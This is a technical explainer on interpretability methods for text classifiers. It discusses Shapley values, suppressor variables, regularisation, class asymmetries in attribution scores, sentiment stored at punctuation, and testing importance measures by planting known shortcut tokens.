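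Most of the measures above give "and" a score of zero here, but "observational" Shapley values do not. They fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones, while the "interventional" version draws them independently. Seeing "and" raises the chance that the sentence contains praise from 60% to 84%, so the observational version gives "and" some of the credit. In a sentence with both features, it gives 0.22 to "and" and 0.50 to praise, while the interventional version gives 0 and 0.72.

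Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The interventional Shapley values for body mass index were zero. The observational ones were not, because body mass index correlates with the features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose. In a loan model, setting the features with the highest interventional scores to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than doing the same with the observational scores. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, the observational scores identified more of the 40. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. For someone who wants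 to know whether a classifier has learned to use "and", the interventional version is better because the observational one can flag a word that the model gives no weight.

Trained networks can also rely on different words from those that correlate most with the label. In *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019) trained a text generator to rewrite SST-2 sentences so that a fixed recurrent network would give them the opposite label. They then compared the words the generator used most with the words that had the highest PMI, and found a rank correlation of 0.49 for the positive class and 0.54 for the negative one. For the positive class, PMI ranked "best", "love" and "fun" highest, while the generator used "but", "come" and "it" most. Some of that difference may come from the generator itself, since common words are easy to fit into a sentence.

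### An uncorrelated feature with a large weight

In the opposite case, a feature has no correlation with the label but gets a large weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two sensors that record brain activity. One picks up the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat.

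Let the label $z$ be +1 or −1 and let $\eta$ be the noise, independent of the label:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

With weights $w = (1, -1)$ the output is $x_1 - x_2 = z$, which is always correct. The weight on $x_2$ is as large in magnitude as the weight on $x_1$, although $x_2$ alone predicts the label no better than chance. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the inputs are $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$. Input times gradient, occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give scores of 4 and −3. Since $x_2$ equals 3 equally often with positive and negative labels, its score of −3 is not evidence for the negative class.

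Suppressors can even outrank the informative feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general case, in which both features contain Gaussian noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ contains the label. The best possible linear classifier has weights in the ratio

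$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the suppressor's weight is about twice that of the informative feature. They went through a long list of importance measures and found that the gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance all give the suppressor a non-zero score. (Their printed result for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, whereas the definition gives $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ for a linear model, but the suppressor gets a score under either formula.)

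Something similar could happen with function words in long reviews. Whatever its verdict, a long review will contain more words of praise and more uses of "the" than a short one. If the verdict affects the number of praise words but not the number of "the"s, a model trained on word counts can subtract a multiple of the "the" count to correct for length. "The" would then have a negative weight despite having no correlation with the label. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, from 2021, calls the effect of suppressors on real explanations hard to estimate and likely to vary between applications.

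### Is the suppressor's score a mistake?

Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, the suppressor's score is a false positive. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues add that users assume such an association whenever they check a model against expert knowledge, so a measure that doesn't guarantee the association can't be used for that check.

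One can defend the score as faithful to the model, since the classifier $x_1 - x_2$ does depend on $x_2$. Take a negative case with $\eta = 3$, where the inputs are 2 and 3 and the output is −1. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to 2, so the classifier gets the case wrong. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, setting $x_2$ to zero in every case cuts the accuracy from 100% to 69%. An importance score of zero for $x_2$ would not reflect this dependence.

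The model's dependence on $x_2$ can also do harm. Suppose that in new data $x_2$ contains noise of the same size but unrelated to the noise in $x_1$. Subtracting $x_2$ then adds noise, and accuracy falls to 64%, lower than with $x_1$ alone.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their version, $x_1$ is the label minus $x_2$ and both weights are 1, so the output equals the label and is statistically independent of $x_2$. If something in the world changed $x_2$, $x_1$ would change with it and the output would stay the same. Occlusion changes $x_2$ but holds $x_1$ fixed, so the output changes, though this combination may never occur in nature. The objection is stronger for brain recordings than for text, where anyone can delete one word and leave the others in place.

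The two sides are largely answering different questions. A suppressor's score correctly reflects the model's reliance on the feature but is misleading as a measure of the feature's association with the label. The disagreement matters more for tests of importance measures. Wilming and colleagues show that measures do better on a common faithfulness test if they assign importance to suppressors. The test removes features and records how much the model's error grows. *Feature salience*, from 2026, concludes that such tests are unsuitable for judging whether a measure can detect shortcuts. That conclusion holds if "shortcut" means a feature associated with the label in the data, but not if the aim is to find everything the model depends on.

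For readers who do want the association, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights of a linear model into what they call an activation pattern, the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

$$a_i \propto \text{Cov}(x_i, f(x))$$

In the two-sensor example the output is $z$, so the pattern is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In the praise example, the same formula gives "and" a positive score even though its weight is zero, because "and" tends to occur where the praise feature is present. The conversion therefore gives no score to inputs that are uncorrelated with the output, but it can give one to an input the model doesn't use.

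*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) tries to extend the remedy beyond linear models. It starts from a local linear approximation, such as LIME's, and converts the weights in a similar way. The paper reports that this method produces fewer false positives than other measures on a synthetic benchmark.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that data alone can't settle the matter. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and both the carbohydrates and the disease raise the blood glucose reading. Observational Shapley values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because it explains a high reading that would otherwise point to the disease. Their alternative treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand, which gives breakfast no importance. This method requires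 a causal diagram, which nobody has for the words in a review dataset. They also reject simply scoring each feature separately against the label, because that misses features that matter only in combination.

### Regularisation and word frequency

In practice, developers rarely train logistic regression on the labels alone. They add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to keep the model from fitting accidents of the training data. The common L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. At the optimum, each weight satisfies

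$$\lambda w_i = \sum_{\text{texts with word } i} (y - \hat{y})$$

where $y$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's probability of positive. The right-hand side is a surplus: the number of positive texts containing the word, minus the number the model expects.

A weight of 1 with $\lambda = 10$ therefore requires a surplus of ten texts. Ten texts are a small discrepancy among the 2,500 sentences with "and", so the weight can stay close to its unpenalised value. A misspelling that occurs in four sentences, all positive, can't produce that surplus. Even if the model gave all four a 50% probability of being positive, the surplus would be two and the weight 0.2. The table gives the weights when each word is in a separate model, with a penalty on the word's weight but not on $w_0$.

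| $\lambda$ | "and" (2,500 sentences) | "excellent" (200) | Misspelling (4, all positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 1.44 | no finite value |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

Without a penalty, the weight of the misspelling grows without limit, since a larger weight always fits its four sentences slightly better. A penalty of 1, the default in the Python library scikit-learn, reduces it to 1.04, still above the weight of "and". At $\lambda = 100$, "and" overtakes "excellent" and scores higher even in a sentence that contains both. Penalties this strong are unusual for a dataset of 5,000 sentences, but weaker ones have the same effect on sentiment words rarer than "excellent".

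The L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, sets a weight to exactly zero unless the surplus at zero weight exceeds $\lambda$. In the same one-word models, that surplus is 250 for "and", 60 for "excellent" and 2 for the misspelling, so any $\lambda$ between 60 and 250 removes "excellent" from its model but keeps "and" in. Chen and colleagues note that L1 also tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group, while the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2, spreads the weight across the group. A zero weight under L1 is poor evidence that a word has no association with the label.

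Regularisation can also give "and" a weight that it would not otherwise have. In the praise example, its weight was zero because the praise feature accounted for the whole correlation. In a real vocabulary, praise consists of many rare adjectives, and the penalty shrinks the weight of each one. The model then underrates sentences with praise and overrates those without it. Since "and" occurs in 70% of sentences with praise and 20% of those without, sentences containing "and" are positive more often than the model predicts. Training therefore raises the weight of "and" to make up for part of the shrinkage.

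A penalty can reduce the influence of suppressors but does not eliminate it. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each and measured the correlation between logistic regression weights and the true location of the signal. It was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2, compared with at least 0.96 for the activation patterns. All three sets of weights included large values in a region that contained no signal.

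Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression to the Pang and Lee sentences, which come from real film reviews. The spurious words with the largest weights included names. "Seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, got a larger negative weight than "failure", and "spielberg" was among the strongly positive words. They looked for spurious words among the 366 whose weights exceeded 1.0 in absolute value. In the fictitious dataset, that cutoff would include "excellent" but leave out "and", even though "and" has the larger average effect on the predictions.

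## Why the same token can score differently in positive and negative texts

A linear model gives "and" the same weight in every text, yet the word can rank high on the importance map of one review and last on the map of another. Models sometimes do treat a word differently in positive and negative texts, but the sign of the score, the choice of output or the shape of the sigmoid can each produce a difference in rank alone.

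### The sign of the score

Suppose a linear model assigns these weights: 0.81 to "and", 1.2 to "moving", 1.0 to "funny", −1.3 to "dull", −0.9 to "slow", and zero to "a" and "film". If a benchmark explains the model's output for the gold label, that output is the logit $f$ for a positive text and $-f$ for a negative one.

| Text | Gold label | Scores for the gold label, highest first |
|---|---|---|
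| "a moving and funny film" | Positive | moving 1.2, funny 1.0, **and 0.81**, a 0, film 0 |
| "a dull and slow film" | Negative | dull 1.3, slow 0.9, a 0, film 0, **and −0.81** |

Masking the three highest-scoring tokens removes "and" from the positive text but not from the negative one. Madsen and colleagues suggest that non-linearity may cause this asymmetry, but a linear model can also produce it when scores are signed. With absolute scores, "and" ranks third in both texts. Its rank can still vary with the surrounding words. In a lukewarm review with no strong adjectives, the same score of 0.81 would rank first.

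Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, compared signed and absolute versions of the same measures on SST-2. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in steps and checked how much further performance fell than under random masking. On their scale, 100% means that performance drops immediately to the level of a fully masked text. The signed versions of occlusion and integrated gradients scored 171% and 106%, while the absolute versions scored 55% and 45%. A signed measure can exceed 100% because the tokens that support the gold label are masked first. The tokens that count against that label remain, and the model switches to the opposite label. Keeping the sign doesn't always help, since input times gradient scored 24% without it and −12% with it, which is worse than random masking.

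According to the same paper, most of the literature does not separate positive from negative contributions, and readers often have to look in the code to find out how a measure handles them. Without knowing this, readers cannot tell whether a gap between the classes comes from the model or from how the measure treats the sign of a contribution.

### One output or two

With a single sigmoid output, switching the class reverses every signed score, not just the gradient ones, so for the same text and the same token

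$$s_i^{\text{neg}} = -s_i^{\text{pos}}$$

The same holds for scores computed from the probability, since $1-p$ falls exactly as fast as $p$ rises. The scores for "positive" and "negative" therefore differ only in sign. (LIME and approximate Shapley values can deviate slightly if each run draws its own random samples.) So if "and" has larger absolute scores in positive reviews than in negative ones, the gap must come from some other difference between those reviews, not from the choice of label.

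Many classifiers have a separate logit for each class instead. The probability of "positive" is then $\sigma(f_{\text{pos}} - f_{\text{neg}})$, which depends only on the difference between the two logits. Anything that raises both equally has no effect on the predictions, but it does change the scores computed from either logit. Here are three ways to store the same weight of 0.81:

| Model | Weight of "and" in $f_{\text{pos}}$ | Weight of "and" in $f_{\text{neg}}$ | Difference |
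|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 1.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

If their other weights match, the three models give identical probabilities for every text. But when a developer explains the gold label's logit, the scores for "and" differ between models. Under model A, they are the same size in positive and negative texts. Under model B, "and" has no importance in negative texts. Under model C, it counts in favour of the gold label in both classes.

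Training does little to remove this ambiguity. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each update changes the final-layer weights of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts. The sum of the two sets of weights therefore stays at its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it. A score computed from one logit depends partly on this arbitrary sum, as do the scores of Madsen and colleagues (2021), who use the gradient of the gold label's logit.

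Explaining the difference $f_{\text{pos}} - f_{\text{neg}}$ restores the exact symmetry of the single-output case. The same applies to a large language model that answers with the word "positive" or "negative". A token may raise the logits of both words, for instance by making a verdict more likely to come next, and only the difference between the logits indicates which one the token favours.

### Saturation of the probability

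Scores computed from the probability depend on how confident the model already is. For example, suppose two texts contain "and", one with a logit of 3 and the other with −3, so the model gives its predicted label a probability of 95% in each. The logit is linear, and the weight of "and" is 0.81 in both texts.

| Measure, applied to the probability of "positive" | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
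| Input times gradient | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Occlusion | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Integrated gradients, empty text at 50% | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients, empty text at 39% | 0.132 | 0.108 |

Under occlusion, "and" is twice as important in the positive text as in the negative one. Deleting it from the positive text lowers the logit from 3 to 2.19, towards the steep middle of the sigmoid. Deleting it from the negative text lowers the logit from −3 to −3.81, where the curve is flatter, so the probability changes less. A word with a negative weight would be more important in the negative text.

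Integrated gradients give the token the same score in both texts only if the baseline lies halfway between them. The last row uses the intercept of −0.46 from the two-word model in the previous section. This intercept makes an empty text lean negative, which is enough to make the scores differ.

Input times gradient gives equal scores here because the model assigns the same probability to its prediction for each text. If it assigned 90% to its negative predictions and 99% to its positive ones, a token with the same weight would score nine times as high in the negative texts.

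All of these gaps disappear when the developer explains the logit. But a network can also level off before the logit. If its internal units reach their maximum after two or three words of praise, adding "and" won't change the logit of an enthusiastic review but may still change that of a lukewarm one. Explaining the logit does not remove this asymmetry, because the effect of "and" depends on the other words in the text.

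### When the effect depends on other words

The simplest model with such an interaction is

$$f = 2P - 2N + A \cdot P$$

where $P$ is 1 if the text contains a word of praise, $N$ is 1 if it contains a word of criticism, and $A$ is 1 if it contains "and". Otherwise each is 0. The last term adds a bonus for "and", but only in the presence of praise.

In "moving and funny", $P = A = 1$ and $f = 3$. The importance measures handle the bonus in different ways:

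- Occlusion sets $A$ to 0, and the output falls from 3 to 2, so "and" scores 1.
- The gradient with respect to $A$ is $P$, which is also 1.
- Integrated gradients start from an empty text and raise $P$ and $A$ together from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $A$ rises from 0 to 1 along the way, and its average is 0.5. (The 50-step formula gives 0.51.)
- The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can arrive. If "and" comes first it adds nothing, and if it comes after the praise it adds 1, so the average is 0.5.

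In "dull and slow", $N = A = 1$ and $f = -2$. There is no praise, so deleting "and" doesn't change $f$, the gradient for "and" is zero along the whole path, and the token adds nothing in either order. All four scores are 0, and they stay 0 when the developer explains the negative class.

The scores of 1 and 0.5 for "and" are compatible because the methods count the bonus differently. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split it evenly between "and" and the praise, so "and" gets 0.5 and the praise gets 2.5, which add up to the output of 3. Occlusion gives "and" 1 and the praise 3. These add up to 4 because deleting either one removes the whole bonus, so occlusion counts it twice.

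This model adds the bonus for "and" whenever the text also contains praise, whatever its gold label, so a negative review with "and" can receive it by praising the lead actor before condemning the film. In the fictitious dataset from the previous section, 1,400 of the 1,500 positive sentences with "and" contain praise, as do 700 of the 1,000 negative ones. The average occlusion score of "and" for the positive class would be 0.93 in the positive sentences and 0.70 in the negative ones. An interaction that is all or nothing in each text can therefore appear as a modest difference between class averages.

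### Why averages need to be separate for each class

An intensifier such as "really" strengthens whatever sentiment the text already has. With $A$ now standing for "really", its part of the logit is $A \cdot (P - N)$. Its occlusion score for the positive class is 1 in "really funny" and −1 in "really dull". If reviewers use it equally often in praise and in criticism, it has no correlation with the label either, so counting texts wouldn't reveal it.

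The next table compares the occlusion scores of three kinds of token. The first two score columns are for the positive class. The pooled averages assume equal numbers of positive texts with only praise and negative texts with only criticism.

| Token's part of the logit | Positive text | Negative text | Pooled, positive class | Pooled, gold label | Pooled, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: $A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
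| Bonus with praise: $A \cdot P$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intensifier: $A \cdot (P - N)$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pooling scores across positive and negative texts loses information whichever score is used. With positive-class scores, the intensifier's effects cancel, so it appears to have no effect. With gold-label scores, the constant token's effects cancel instead, although it pushes every text towards "positive". Absolute scores register both tokens but don't distinguish between them. The token that works only with praise gets the same positive-class and absolute scores as a constant token with half the weight, and the same gold-label score as an intensifier with half the strength.

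Averaging the signed scores separately for positive and negative texts, using the same output for both, distinguishes all three. Reporting the number of texts behind each average also helps, because class balance affects pooled scores. If a dataset goes from equal numbers of positive and negative texts to three positive texts for every negative one, the intensifier's pooled positive-class score rises from 0 to 0.5 with no change in the model.

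Class differences also affect tests that delete or alter the input. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) covers four datasets and five importance measures. The effectiveness of each way of altering the input varied substantially between classes, and the strategies with the best overall results often had the largest class differences. Those experiments used time series, but masking words in reviews can cause a similar problem. If a model classifies a fully masked text as negative, masking will eventually flip its positive predictions, while many of its negative predictions can remain negative no matter how many important words are masked.

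### Testing for an interaction

A gap between the class averages does not prove that the model has learned an interaction. To check for one directly, delete two tokens $i$ and $j$ separately and then together:

$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus \{i,j\}})$$

This is the occlusion score of $i$ with $j$ in the text, minus its occlusion score with $j$ removed. If the logit is a sum of word weights, the result is zero for every pair. With $i$ as "and" and $j$ as the praise in "moving and funny", the example model gives $3 - 2 - 0 + 0 = 1$. For "and" and the criticism in "dull and slow", it gives $-2 + 2 - 0 + 0 = 0$. For "really" and "dull" in "really dull", it gives $-3 + 2 - 0 + 0 = -1$.

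The test has to use the logit, or the difference between the two logits, because the sigmoid itself creates interactions. For a linear model with no intercept and weights of 2 for "funny" and 0.81 for "and", the same calculation on the probabilities gives −0.13.

Redundant words can hide an interaction. "Moving and funny" has two words of praise, and in the example model either one is enough for $P = 1$. If someone pairs "and" with "funny" alone, "moving" still triggers the bonus and the test returns $3 - 2 - 3 + 2 = 0$. The test therefore has to pair "and" with all the sentiment words together. Pairing "and" with each of the other tokens in turn is a quick first screen, since a text of 20 tokens needs only 40 runs of the model, but a zero from that screen does not rule out an interaction.

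Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, so part of the result may reflect how the model handles broken sentences. To prevent this, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also fine-tune on masked texts. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random 0% to 100% of the tokens in the other half. This did not reduce performance on unmasked text in any of their 16 datasets. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse on fully masked inputs than a rule that always guesses the most common label, so their output may be unreliable when several tokens are missing.

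To test for class asymmetry, one could average $I_{ij}$ separately over positive and negative texts. A positive average in positive texts and a near-zero average in negative texts would be consistent with a token that raises the score only when it appears with praise. Averages of opposite sign would be consistent with an intensifier, which strengthens whichever sentiment is already present.

### Sentiment stored at commas and function words

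In a transformer, a token's position can matter for reasons that have little to do with the token itself. The network keeps a vector, called a hidden state, at every position and updates it in each layer with information from other positions. By the middle layers, the state at a comma may contain a summary of the clause before it.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found such summaries of sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used short template reviews to find a direction in the space of hidden states along which positive and negative texts differ. They then tested Pythia-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on SST sentences that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer cut accuracy to 62%, while removing random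 directions changed almost nothing. Although a comma expresses no sentiment, removing the sentiment direction only at the commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect.

A second experiment used stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing the values at the preference phrases, but not at the commas after them, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Replacing only those at the commas reduced it by 37%. In a version with full stops, the effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the phrases before them. Adding 22 irrelevant tokens to the story raised the ratio to 1.15. If the same holds for real reviews, punctuation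 may matter more in long IMDB reviews than in SST sentences, but the experiment did not test that.

These results concern hidden states, whereas the importance measures in most highlighted maps score input tokens. A token's score can differ completely from the effect of its hidden state. Let $S$ be 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and suppose that the model's output is $3S$, of which one third passes through the comma's hidden state. Erasing the sentiment in that state lowers the output for a positive text from 3 to 2. If the comma is deleted from the input instead, the model may pass the same information through another position, in which case the output stays at 3 and the comma's occlusion score is zero. Tigges and colleagues dealt with a related problem in the story experiment by freezing the attention patterns, because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the commas they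 had changed.

Gradient scores on the input also tend to be high for the word the information came from. A change to the embedding of "funny" affects the output both directly and through the comma's hidden state, and the gradient at "funny" includes both effects. Attention weights apply to hidden states, so they are more likely to highlight the comma.

Later work gives the general idea limited support. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) tested how well a text's topic can be predicted from the hidden states of its function words. They used 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties and two encoder models, which process text in both directions. For each layer, they averaged the states at determiners, pronouns and prepositions, then trained a logistic regression to predict the specialty from the average. In early layers, the predictions were much worse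 than those from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but from around layer 19 the two were almost level. The study did not cover sentiment or conjunctions such as "and", and a new classifier may extract information that the original model does not use.

Models seem to vary a lot in how much they depend on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. In each layer, they set the states at all full stops and question marks to zero, then kept only those states and set the rest to zero. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in DeepSeek, and none in Gemma. Even the GPT-2 result depends heavily on the question mark, which comes at the end of the prompt in their examples. A model of this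 type usually produces its answer from the last position, so we would expect the information to end up there.

There is less evidence from deleting tokens in the input. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing stopwords, articles and commas consistently lowered performance on a general knowledge test and a long-document test, even when only irrelevant ones were removed. Neither is a sentiment task, but the finding makes it plausible that a function word can have a real occlusion score without correlating with a label.

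Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) also qualify the idea of a single sentiment direction in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They wrote up 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome in eight styles, and compared the hidden states of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The average difference between good and bad pointed in nearly the same direction across styles. But in a typical pair, removing that direction left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied with tone and audience. Erasing one direction at a comma may therefore leave some sentiment behind. For Pythia on SST, it probably left little that the model used, because accuracy fell by 19 points when Tigges and colleagues replaced the entire comma state with an average one, compared with 18 points when they erased only the direction.

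When a comma or an "and" gets a high score on the input, its average scores by class can help show why. If the model relies partly on that position to carry sentiment from the surrounding words, and can't fully reroute it when the token is missing, the token acts like an intensifier. Its positive-class score is above zero in positive texts and below zero in negative ones, and another neutral word in the same place should score about the same. If the model has instead learned "and" as a sign of praise, the positive-class score should be above zero in positive texts and zero or higher in negative ones, and it should shrink when another connective replaces "and".

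## Choosing an importance measure by planting a known shortcut

Importance measures disagree, and on real data nobody knows which one is right. For instance, the name "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient norm and the lowest from input times gradient. Even LIME's own ranking of the word changed, from lowest in the paper by Bastings and colleagues to mid-range in a later blog post by two of the paper's authors, Filippova and Ebert (2022). LIME's random sampling or a different masking token could explain the change.

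Bastings and colleagues train a model on data in which they have planted a shortcut, so they know which tokens an importance measure should rank highest.

### The protocol

1. Define a shortcut, for example "a text containing the token #0 is negative".
2. Draw texts at random from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set each label by the shortcut, whatever the text says. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger, so one training text in six contains the shortcut. Build a test set in the same way, with the shortcut in every text.
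3. Train two models of the same type, one on the original data and one on the mixed data.
4. Verify that the second model uses the shortcut.
5. Run each importance measure on the second model's predictions.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

Bastings and colleagues use three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** The presence of #0 or #1 fixes the label.
- **Token in context.** #0 or #1 fixes the label only if a third special token is in the same text.
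- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens must be present, and whichever comes first fixes the label. With the tokens named "zeroa" and "onea", the blog post's example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" belongs to class 0. Without "onea", it keeps its original positive label.

The two-token versions imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone doesn't indicate the verdict. Here, Bastings and colleagues also put one token of the pair into some of the original texts, without changing the label, to keep the model from learning to treat any text with an odd token as synthetic.

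Accuracy on synthetic test sets shows whether the models learned the planted shortcut. Every model trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% right, while the models trained on the original data got 50%. The synthetic labels are unrelated to the wording of the reviews, so only the shortcut can explain the difference. The mixed-data models must ignore "charming" and "fun" when the planted tokens contradict them. On ordinary film reviews, their accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original models', averaged over the three shortcuts.

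### Precision at k and mean rank

Let $G(x)$ be the set of planted tokens that determine the label of text $x$, $k$ their number, and $\text{top}_r(x)$ the $r$ tokens with the highest scores. Over a test set $D$,

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \min\{r : G(x) \subseteq \text{top}_r(x)\}$$

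Precision at $k$ is the share of planted tokens among the top $k$. Mean rank is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. Suppose a measure ranks the tokens of the example sentence in the order "onea", "fun", "charming", "zeroa", then the other three. The planted tokens are "onea" and "zeroa". Only one of them is in the top two, so precision at 2 is 0.5, and the second is in fourth place, so the rank is 4. If "zeroa" came last, precision at 2 would still be 0.5, but the rank would be 7.

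### Results for the LSTM and BERT

Each cell below gives precision at $k$, with the mean rank in brackets. Integrated gradients use 100 steps and the logit unless the row lists different settings. LIME uses 3,000 perturbed texts.

**LSTM**

| Measure | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.06 (11) | 0.10 (16) | 0.10 (17) | 0.00 (120) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) |
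| Gradient norm | 0.95 (1) | 0.50 (11) | 0.51 (15) | 1.00 (1) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) |
| Gradient mean | 0.28 (7) | 0.23 (21) | 0.28 (20) | 0.25 (152) | 0.27 (123) | 0.20 (153) |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 (1) | 0.76 (8) | 0.92 (3) | 1.00 (1) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.72 (11) | 0.83 (6) | 0.99 (1) | 0.67 (118) | 0.80 (97) |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.87 (6) | 0.71 (12) | 1.00 (1) | 0.71 (112) | 0.79 (94) |
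| LIME, unknown-word token | 1.00 (1) | 0.84 (6) | 0.85 (4) | 1.00 (1) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) |
| LIME, deletion | 1.00 (1) | 0.72 (7) | 0.77 (8) | 0.99 (1) | 0.73 (76) | 0.77 (50) |

**BERT**

| Measure | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 0.99 (1) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) |
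| Gradient mean, logit | 0.41 (12) | 0.44 (21) | 0.42 (21) | 0.41 (132) | 0.38 (203) | 0.41 (206) |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 (17) | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.59 (106) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (189) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 (16) | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.59 (105) | 0.35 (213) | 0.50 (190) |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 (2) | 0.58 (13) | 0.71 (6) | 0.99 (1) | 0.62 (110) | 0.61 (82) |
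| The same, from the probability | 0.48 (5) | 0.37 (14) | 0.56 (8) | 0.80 (17) | 0.34 (115) | 0.48 (93) |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 (1) | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) | 0.99 (2) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) |
| LIME, mask token | 0.98 (1) | 0.62 (13) | 0.78 (5) | 0.93 (13) | 0.76 (105) | 0.67 (52) |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94 (1) | 0.63 (13) | 0.65 (4) | 1.00 (1) | 0.78 (96) | 0.74 (27) |

For BERT, the gradient norm is clearly the best choice. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. The same measure does badly on the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, where a precision of 0.50 with a mean rank of 11 or more suggests that it usually finds one planted token and ranks the other much lower. No measure is best for the LSTM in every case. Input times gradient is best on ordered pairs in SST-2, but on IMDB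 it takes an average of 212 tokens to cover a token-in-context shortcut.

Almost every measure finds a single-token shortcut in the LSTM, so a test with only such shortcuts would have made the measures look interchangeable. Text length also matters. With BERT and the unknown-word token, LIME gives the token-in-context shortcut a mean rank of 7 in SST-2 but 97 in the longer IMDB texts, which is too far down the list for most people to read.

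Implementation details can matter more than the choice of measure. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length cuts precision from 0.99 to 0.41 on single tokens in SST-2, probably because positive and negative components cancel. Bastings and colleagues think averaging explains why an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time. For integrated gradients on the logit, the baseline mattered more than the number of steps. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps hardly changed the results, whereas replacing the zero baseline with the mask token raised BERT's single-token precision on SST-2 from 0.29 to 0.71.

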